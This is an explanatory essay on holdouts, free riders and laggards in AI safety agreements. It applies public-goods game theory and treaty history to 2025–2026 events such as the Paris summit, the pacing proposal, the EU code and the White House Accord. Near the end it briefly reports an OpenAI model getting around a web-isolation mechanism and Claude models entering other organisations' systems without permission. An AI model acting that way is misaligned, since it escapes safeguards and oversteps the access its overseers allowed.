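# Holdouts, free riders and laggard compliance in AI safety agreements

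## What are holdouts, free riders and laggards, and when does one of them matter?

An international agreement binds only the states that accept it. No world government can tax a country for staying out, so every treaty on arms, pollution or disease has had to cope with outsiders and with members who do less than they promised. Agreements to restrict dangerous artificial intelligence face the same problem with both companies and states. Most proposals ask the *frontier developers*, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which people in the field call *pacing*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts. If some developers ignore such a slowdown, it may protect nobody,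 or it may work almost as well as a universal one. The result depends a good deal on who stays out, why, and how the danger arises.

### Four ways to let an agreement down

A *holdout* refuses to join an agreement whose success depends on its participation. The United States, for example, declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, wrote in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that without the United States the treaty would make no material difference to the amount of these gases in the atmosphere.

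A *free rider* benefits from others' restraint without doing its share. If one country keeps using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer while all the others ban them, it gets nearly the same protection from the sun as they do and saves the expense of switching.

A *laggard* has joined an agreement but meets its obligations late or only in part. France and Germany, for example, belonged to the euro countries' pact on government deficits but repeatedly exceeded its limit. The enforcement system broke down in late 2003, and Barrett concluded that the threat of punishment had never been credible.

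A *defector* is a member that breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, or leaves it in order to do what it forbids. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme. Secrecy alone doesn't make a member a defector. Chinese authorities hid the SARS outbreak, but the health regulations then in force required them to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

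The labels can overlap (a holdout may also be free riding), but they are worth keeping apart because the remedies differ. A free rider agrees with the aim. It prefers a treaty that binds everyone to no treaty, but would most like one that binds everyone else. The members of the agreement, the *coalition*, can therefore change its incentives, for instance by refusing to trade with countries that stay out. A holdout may reject the aim itself, or care about it too little to accept the burden. Threats might still persuade it to join, but so might money or better evidence of the danger. The ozone treaty needed both money and threats. Rich countries stood to gain most from it, so from 1990 they covered the extra costs of developing countries that joined, and the treaty restricted trade with any that did not.

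The first question about a laggard is whether it is unwilling or unable to comply. Some poor countries wanted to be rid of smallpox but lacked the means, such as clinics, and penalties would not have provided those. Others can respond to a defector only after they detect it.

Free riders and holdouts are easy to confuse in AI. A government that thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy sees no safety benefit in other countries' restraint, only a chance to overtake them. Offering it a fairer share of the burden does not address its disbelief in the risk.

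### How separate efforts add up

How much harm one outsider does depends on how individual efforts combine into a shared result. Economists call a stable climate or a world without smallpox a public good, because one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can shut a country out. They had traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules, in which the amount equals either the smallest contribution or the largest. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells his classic illustration of the smallest-contribution rule, in which people on an island build dykes against the sea and the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection.

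Barrett applied this scheme to world politics in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In the examples from Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, slowing climate change depends on the sum of efforts, eradicating polio on the weakest link, and deflecting an asteroid on the single best effort.

In a hypothetical example, five countries, A to E, can each make up to 10 units of effort, and each unit costs $1 billion.

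- **Sum (cutting emissions).** Each unit, wherever a country makes it, is worth $0.4 billion to all five. If everyone makes the full effort, 50 units bring each country $20 billion for $10 billion spent. If E drops out, the total falls to 40 units and the benefit to $16 billion each.
- **Weakest link (eradicating a disease).** Only the lowest effort counts, and each unit of it is worth $2 billion to every country. Full effort by all again brings each $20 billion. If E does nothing, the lowest effort is zero and so is the benefit.
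- **Single best effort (deflecting an asteroid).** Only the highest effort counts, again at $2 billion a unit to every country. If E does nothing, the highest effort is still 10, and everyone still gets $20 billion.

| Net gain, in billions of dollars | Each country, if all five take part | E, if it stays out | Each of the other four, if E stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 0 | −10 |
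| Single best effort | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Under the weakest-link rule, E can ruin the outcome for everyone, but it has no reason to, because it would lose its own $10 billion gain. Under the best-effort rule, E's absence doesn't hurt the others, and E is most tempted to leave. Only one of the five countries needs to fly an asteroid mission, so each would prefer to leave it to another, and if they all do, no mission flies. These cases illustrate Hirshleifer's theoretical result that the shortfall in contributions is milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-effort rule, than when contributions are simply added up. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people who contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

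So free riders are mostly a problem for sums and best efforts. A weakest-link project can fail because a holdout values the result too little. Suppose eradication is worth only $0.5 billion a unit to E. Full effort would then cost E $10 billion and bring it only $5 billion, so it refuses. If the other four each pay E $2 billion, E ends up $3 billion ahead and each of them still nets $8 billion. Mistrust can also sink the project, since no country wants to spend $10 billion unless it is sure the other four will too. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* distinguishes these two cases. In one, countries need only an assurance that the rest will act. In the other, the last "recalcitrant" country gains too little even after everyone else has finished, and needs a reward or a penalty.

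On Barrett's reading, smallpox was the easier case, but eradication still only narrowly succeeded. About $100 million of international assistance over a decade produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, Brazil and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programmes, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, and dedicated funding from 1967 was critical in getting countries to scale up. A project can be well worth its cost to every participant and still stall because a small amount of funding is missing where it is needed.

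Size matters under the other two rules. A climate treaty suffers far more if the United States ignores it than if Monaco does. A best effort depends on whether any one country gains enough to pay the whole cost. In the example, A would launch the rocket alone if it had to, because it would gain $20 billion and the launch costs $10 billion. If the launch cost $30 billion, no country would pay for it alone, and the five would have to split the cost to get their combined gain of $100 billion.

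### Which rule fits AI safety?

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply each of the three rules to a different part of AI safety. A breakthrough in proving that a system will behave as intended depends on the single best effort, because one laboratory can make it and everyone can adopt it. Common testing standards need contributions from many countries. Safe development depends on the weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place may endanger all the others.

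An agreement to restrict AI requires restraint, which one party cannot supply on behalf of the others, because one company's caution does not cancel another's recklessness. The current dispute is over who could be the weakest link, and there are two main answers.

On the first answer, one reckless developer is enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If the system turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, the catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike. Because a developer suffers the same loss whoever causes it, the loss cancels out when the developer weighs deploying now against waiting, and a bigger potential disaster doesn't make anyone more willing to wait. If that is right, fear alone won't stop an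 outsider that can build such a system, so the coalition has to include every developer that can.

On the second answer, the danger comes only from the most capable system in existence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes this in its model, where two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The risk of disaster is zero until the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, and then depends on the size of the gap. The less advanced firm adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead, however fast it advances.

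An invented scale shows how the two answers differ. The coalition's developers stop at level 100, and two outsiders are at levels 60 and 40, each gaining 20 points a year. If only systems above 100 are dangerous, the outsiders are harmless for two and three years respectively, and the coalition can spend that time on safety research or on winning them over. If a careless developer can cause a global catastrophe at level 50, the outsider at 60 is already a threat and the one at 40 will be in six months.

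So the disagreement is partly about how capable a system has to be before it can do worldwide harm if handled carelessly. The threshold probably varies with the harm. Hacking doesn't require a frontier model. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a freely downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That is far from a global catastrophe, but it shows that serious harm is coming within reach of developers behind the frontier. An AI that escapes human control altogether seems more likely to come from a leading developer.

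Many disagreements about AI agreements stem from this choice, including those over how many states must sign, how hard to press the ones that won't, and how long a pause can last. Some plans combine elements of both options. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the United States and China in charge and limits decision-making power to a few parties, but it also seeks assurance that nobody else is advancing.

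### Who leads, and by how much?

If an outsider far enough behind the frontier is harmless, it helps to know how far behind outsiders are. The leaders are American. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with 174 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October.

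Much of the American advantage lies in *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Frontier models require a great deal of it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them or refuse to sell them, which is harder to do with ideas. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

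The followers are closer than those shares suggest. The usual way to measure their lag is through *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

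Other measures give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites another Epoch estimate, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. But Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted an index on which Kimi trailed only one model.

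The true gap may be wider than the smallest of these numbers. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. When Epoch gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Still, three to seven months fairly summarizes the published estimates, and it is much shorter than a pause of several years. A state with no AI industry of its own is much further behind in what it can build, but it can download the models the followers release.

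All these figures measure how long ago the leader passed a given point. An agreement depends more on *catch-up time*, which is how long a follower would need to reach the level at which a paused leader stopped. That time can shrink during a pause even if the follower pauses too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works through a case in which both sides stop developing their models but keep adding compute. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower could close it faster with more chips. Over two years of full compliance, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

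## Why refuse an agreement that would leave everyone better off?

One reason to refuse is to free ride. Economists study this choice with a game in which governments first decide whether to sign, and the signatories then decide together what to do. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used an early version of the game and concluded that treaties can achieve little when no third party enforces them. He returned to the question in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

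### Twenty countries and a treaty

Suppose 20 identical countries can each either restrain a harmful activity or continue it. A country that restrains the activity gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that does this alone has a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all 20 restrain it, each has a net gain of 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

The signatories do whatever is best for them as a group. If there are only three, each would lose 0.5 by restraining themselves, so they don't, but if there are four, each would gain 0.5, so they do.

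| Number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not restrain) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – |

Economists call a coalition *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining. An agreement that meets both conditions is *self-enforcing*. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

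The coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to zero. If a fifth country joined, its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5, so it stays out.

The coalition of 20 fails the first test. A country that leaves gets 19 instead of 16.5, because the other 19 keep restraining themselves. They could threaten to stop, but the threat isn't credible because they would each give up 15.5 to punish one country. So only four countries restrain themselves, and the total gain is 66, a fifth of the 330 possible if all 20 did.

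Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved the general rule for this kind of game, which is that the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. If all the countries decide at once, the game doesn't determine which four will sign. If they decide in turn, the first 16 refuse and the last four have to sign, so every government has a reason to announce its refusal early.

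Under this rule, more countries sign when they have less to gain from cooperating. If the cost of restraint fell to 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 18.5 to each country, yet only two would sign. At a cost of 19.5, all 20 would sign, for a gain of 0.5 each. Members can credibly threaten to stop restraining themselves only when they barely benefit from restraint. Barrett concluded that large treaties are easiest to sustain when there is little to gain from them.

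### What the result depends on

The example assumes that countries are identical, that each restrains itself fully or not at all, that nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefit, and that there are no payments or penalties. It also assumes that members keep their promises, so the bad result comes from countries not joining rather than from cheating.

The limit stays at four even if countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector the next year. Barrett allowed for such punishment, but only if the punishers would not prefer to call it off. Suppose a country that breaks the agreement must make amends by restraining alone for one period while the others take a break. In a group of four, each of the others gets 1 in that period by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving at once, so they carry out the punishment. In a group of 20, each would get 1 by punishing and 16.5 by forgiving,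 so they would forgive. Countries foresee this, so the threat of punishment does not deter them from defecting.

Letting countries choose how much to cut does not help much either. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that a coalition then rewards a new member by doing more and punishes a departing one by doing less. But Harstad (2024) shows in *On International Cooperation* that when each further cut costs more than the last, at most three countries join, however large the benefit.

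A leaver's expectations about what the others will do matter far more. The standard test assumes that the other members stay as long as restraint still benefits them. Grabisch and colleagues describe models in which countries look further ahead and consider whether one exit would lead to more. If exits continue until the remaining members prefer to stay, then with the payoffs above they stop at 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 members. A country leaving the full coalition would expect it to shrink to 16 members, which would give the leaver a payoff of 16, slightly less than the 16.5 it already has. So the same costs and benefits can support a coalition of four or 20, depending on what governments expect of one another.

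Negotiators similarly try to make the treaty depend on every signature. Almost all environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). If the minimum were all 20 countries, any country that refused would prevent the treaty from taking effect and get nothing, so all would sign. But if one did refuse, the other 19 would have every reason to rewrite the clause and go ahead. Barrett also noticed that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly reassure countries that they won't be acting alone. Countries can bargain over the minimum too, and *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that a country with enough bargaining power may get one that lets it free ride.

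Harstad describes a remedy that depends on how long an agreement lasts. If a country drops out, the rest may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will return. Under a short climate agreement they invest little in clean technology, because a country that has lowered the cost of its own cuts can expect a tougher target in the next round. The low investment also hurts the country that left, which discourages leaving and allows a much larger coalition to hold. Grabisch and colleagues found in their own model that charging countries for leaving can also enlarge the coalition. In the 20-country example, any penalty on outsiders above 2.5 would make staying in worthwhile.

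### Refusals that are not free riding

A free rider would sign if the treaty would fail without it, as the fourth country does in the example. Many other refusers would not sign even then, or would sign only a different treaty.

Some would refuse because they doubt the danger, even if the treaty depended on their signature, like the country that valued eradication too little to pay for it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, urge the United States to reject binding limits on AI partly because they think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A country that sees some danger may still refuse. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always cut corners can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance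 that they avoid a ruinous accident. Unless the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%, both do better by cutting corners. Only evidence can overcome this kind of refusal, preferably from tests that the sceptic's own scientists can repeat.

Others accept that the danger is real but doubt that their rivals will keep their promises. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 partly because opponents argued that other countries could test in secret. Inspections are the natural way to address this fear, but McBride and Thierer doubt that they would work for AI, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that states and companies guard closely.

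Some holdouts resent rules that freeze someone else's lead, and that objection needs a different remedy. India refused to join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but barred all other members from getting any. An AI agreement that froze every developer at its current level would invite the same complaint, because American companies would stay ahead for as long as it lasted. Better inspections would not address this complaint. The leaders would have to accept tighter limits than the rest or share the benefits of their lead.

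Domestic industries can also keep a government from joining an agreement or complying with it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists breaches of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, that served protected producers, among them American sugar quotas, Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports, and European subsidies for oilseeds. One remedy is to compensate the losers, and another is to give a different industry a reason to oppose the protection. Under GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, adopts rulings and permits retaliation unless every member objects, so a country's exporters now have more to lose when it shelters another industry.

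Some states refuse for status. France under Charles de Gaulle would not sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because he regarded an independent nuclear force as essential to the country's rank. A founding role or a seat on the governing body may satisfy such a state, and the others give up little by offering one unless more states want seats than are available.

One refusal can rest on several of these motives. McBride and Thierer doubt the danger, expect rivals to cheat, and fear that rivals will use American restraint to catch up. Someone persuaded of the danger could still reject a treaty for the other two reasons.

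### The price of penalties and of ambition

Heavier penalties deter cheating, but they also make joining riskier if honest members might be punished by mistake. Suppose a developer gains 10 from an agreement and loses 4 by obeying it. Secretly breaking it avoids that loss and brings in another 5. Inspectors catch half of the cheats and wrongly punish one honest member in ten. The penalty must then be at least 22.5 to deter cheating, and no more than 60 for an honest developer to join.

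If inspectors wrongly punish three honest members in ten, deterring cheats would take a penalty of 45. But honest developers won't join if the penalty is above 20, so no penalty works. If the inspectors instead catch nine cheats in ten and wrongly punish honest members only at the original rate, a penalty of 11.25 is enough to deter cheating. Better inspection can therefore make an agreement workable when raising the penalty would drive honest developers away.

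States can also escape a penalty that applies only to members because, as Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, they can normally withdraw from a treaty after giving notice. He argues that a punishment that keeps countries from leaving should also keep them from cheating, since the worst thing a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This holds if the other members notice the cheating, which is less certain for AI because a member might train a forbidden model in secret, whereas a withdrawal is public.

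The second trade-off concerns how much a treaty requires. States comply with most of their treaties even though violations seldom bring punishment, and a school of legal scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states may be choosing treaties they can keep without effort, just as a school orchestra that gives up rehearsing but still makes few mistakes may be playing easier pieces. The proper measure is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

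By that measure, much of the good compliance record looks less impressive. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. The second, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s was much deeper, and they cheated on it. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came to nearly 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

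Downs and colleagues also calculated how quickly the need for punishment grows as a treaty demands more. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if any breach brings two periods of renewed high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. They admit that some deep agreements have lasted with little enforcement, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. But they suspect that the missile agreement looks deeper than it was, because the Soviet system whose behaviour it changed was disappearing.

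If a deep treaty requires too much of its members, a shallower one may attract enough extra members to make up for its lower ambition. Harstad models ambition as the weight *w* that each member gives to the others' interests. At *w* = 1 members do everything that would benefit the group, and at *w* = 0 they consider only their own interests. The largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/*w* members, which is three at *w* = 1, five at *w* = 0.5 and 21 at *w* = 0.1. Each member does the same amount in all three cases, because having more partners exactly offsets the lower weight on each one. Twenty-one countries therefore achieve seven times as much as three. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) likewise finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements can do better than narrow, deep and long ones.

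This is poor guidance for AI. Harstad's argument favours shallow treaties only where many important countries have yet to be persuaded to join, but only a few states can build the most capable AI systems. Modest emissions cuts by many countries also add up to a large cut, whereas getting more states to accept an AI limit doesn't help if the limit is too high to prevent a dangerous system.

### How far does the game fit AI?

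Agreement is easier when fewer parties are involved. A stable coalition of four is far too small among 20 countries, but it would include everyone who matters if only four could build dangerous AI. In Barrett's game, two countries always both sign if joint restraint would benefit them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that violations are easier to spot among a handful of laboratories, although each deal still takes effort to negotiate and verify.

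The players are also very unequal, but it is less clear that this helps. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that stable coalitions remained tiny. Grabisch and colleagues review other work that produces large coalitions of unequal countries, but only by including members that contribute little to the common good. States without advanced AI could enlarge an AI safety agreement in much the same way.

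The biggest difference is that an AI defector may be among the victims. In the 20-country example, a country that leaves loses only the small part of the benefit that its own contribution provided. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a race between two blocs in which a defector improves its chance of winning but brings back the risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm both sides. Whether a bloc still wants to defect depends on which effect is larger.

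Writers on AI disagree about whether one side gains by racing when the other holds back. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is so dangerous that it becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, using payoffs of 5 for each country if neither races and 3 for a country that races alone.

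Those payoffs are assumptions, and most of the dispute is about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, winning the race alone is worth 16, and a catastrophe leaves it with zero. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the lone racer can expect 14.4, which is more than 10, so the country again faces a prisoner's dilemma. Above 37.5%, holding back is better. If the country counts catastrophe as −100 instead of zero, that threshold falls to just over 5%. So two governments that disagree only about the odds could be playing different games. The optimism in *Against racing to AGI* depends on the leading nations coming to understand the risks.

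Believing in the risk is not enough either. As in the preemption model described earlier, a country that fears disaster still has little reason to wait if its rival will race regardless. A trust dilemma can settle with both sides holding back or both racing, and fear of catastrophe favours restraint only when each side can see that the other is holding back.

The two-bloc model suggests comparing agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. A breach gains little if the other side discovers it within weeks and can quickly match it. But if the breach would stay hidden until the defector had an unbeatable lead, even a government that takes the danger seriously could find it worth a considerable risk.

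## Who has stayed out of AI safety agreements, and who has signed and fallen short?

None of the main AI agreements made between 2024 and 2026 limits how capable a system may become, so no government has yet had to decide whether to break an AI treaty in secret. Signatories agree instead to statements of principle, published safety plans and outside audits. Those that refused to join have faced very minor consequences, and many that joined have had to do little.

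### Paris, February 2025

About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement listed shared aims, such as making AI safe, transparent and widely accessible, but did not require signatories to do anything.

Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. Critics suspected that Britain mostly wanted to stay close to Washington. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute,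 which fits its stated concern about national security but would also have pleased Washington.

The statement offered its signatories no money, technology or market access, so neither country lost anything measurable by staying out.

### The slowdown that neither capital wanted

The pacing proposal of September 2026 was much more demanding. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay warning that rogue AI agents, systems that act on their own, might take over the internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival developers backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

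Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. If the lead is three to seven months, as most of the estimates given earlier suggest, this limit allows a slowdown of months rather than years.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the call for a slowdown was just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Two months later, Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The record doesn't show whether the company had slowed, because outsiders can't tell how capable its model would otherwise have been.

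President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

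Trump gave two reasons. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him on 26 September comparing fears about AI to climate change and other "hoaxes", and saying that people who want brakes want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also cited the US lead as a reason against joint safety work, saying that a country that is leading does not "open it up". Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

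The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued against a moratorium on different grounds, saying the United States would "lose the race to China". This is hard to reconcile with Trump's boast about the US lead. A country with a large lead can slow down for a while and stay ahead, so if even a short moratorium would lose the race, the lead must be small. If large and small leads are both treated as reasons to keep going, opponents of a moratorium will probably keep opposing it whatever the size of the lead.

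Trump had faced few consequences for the refusal by the end of September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the Senate's bipartisan talks on regulation had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, who took part in them, hoped to resume them after the November elections.

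Chinese officials did not welcome the proposal either. When asked about the American calls on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was milder a day later. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that China takes the risks seriously and wants safeguards strengthened promptly to stop AI from getting out of control. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework the day before.

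Neither statement offered or ruled out a mutual slowdown. Many in China saw the American calls as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and Trump's remarks about keeping the lead can only have strengthened that view. India made much the same objection to the nuclear treaty.

The two governments did agree to something smaller during Xi's visit to Washington in late September: a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. On 28 September, Guo confirmed that China would keep talking to the United States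 directly but maintained that the UN should lead (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

The next round of talks had not yet taken place by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

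Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in the same week the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is a trade and security pact, not a safety agreement. Still, when asked about it, another Chinese spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings and ideological lines in AI, according to the news site Jiemian (界面) in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). A safety coalition that begins as an American club would probably meet the same objection.

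### Meta, xAI and the European code

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not the company signs anything. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that shows companies one way to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

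xAI was therefore a holdout on copyright and transparency but not, on paper, on safety. A simple count of signatures would miss this. Refusal also had a price here, though a small one. Companies that sign have a recognised way to show that they obey the law, while Meta has to demonstrate it by other means and can expect more questions from regulators. It can still sell its products in Europe.

### The White House Accord

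Meta turned down the European code, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later came up with the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026) collects in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support, and Trump and the executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026, fourteen months after Meta turned down the code.

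The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
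- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (by then part of Musk's SpaceX) and Nvidia. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down. The Accord had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

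The Accord scores poorly on Downs and colleagues' test of depth because the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. But existing controls do not always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. An outside auditor with real access might have caught such weaknesses earlier, so the third layer could turn out to be more useful than the rest.

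Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the Accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the European code and an earlier set of commitments in Seoul, so general hostility to safety pledges is unlikely to be the reason. They lost nothing under the Accord by staying out, because it gives its members no benefit that it could withhold from non-members.

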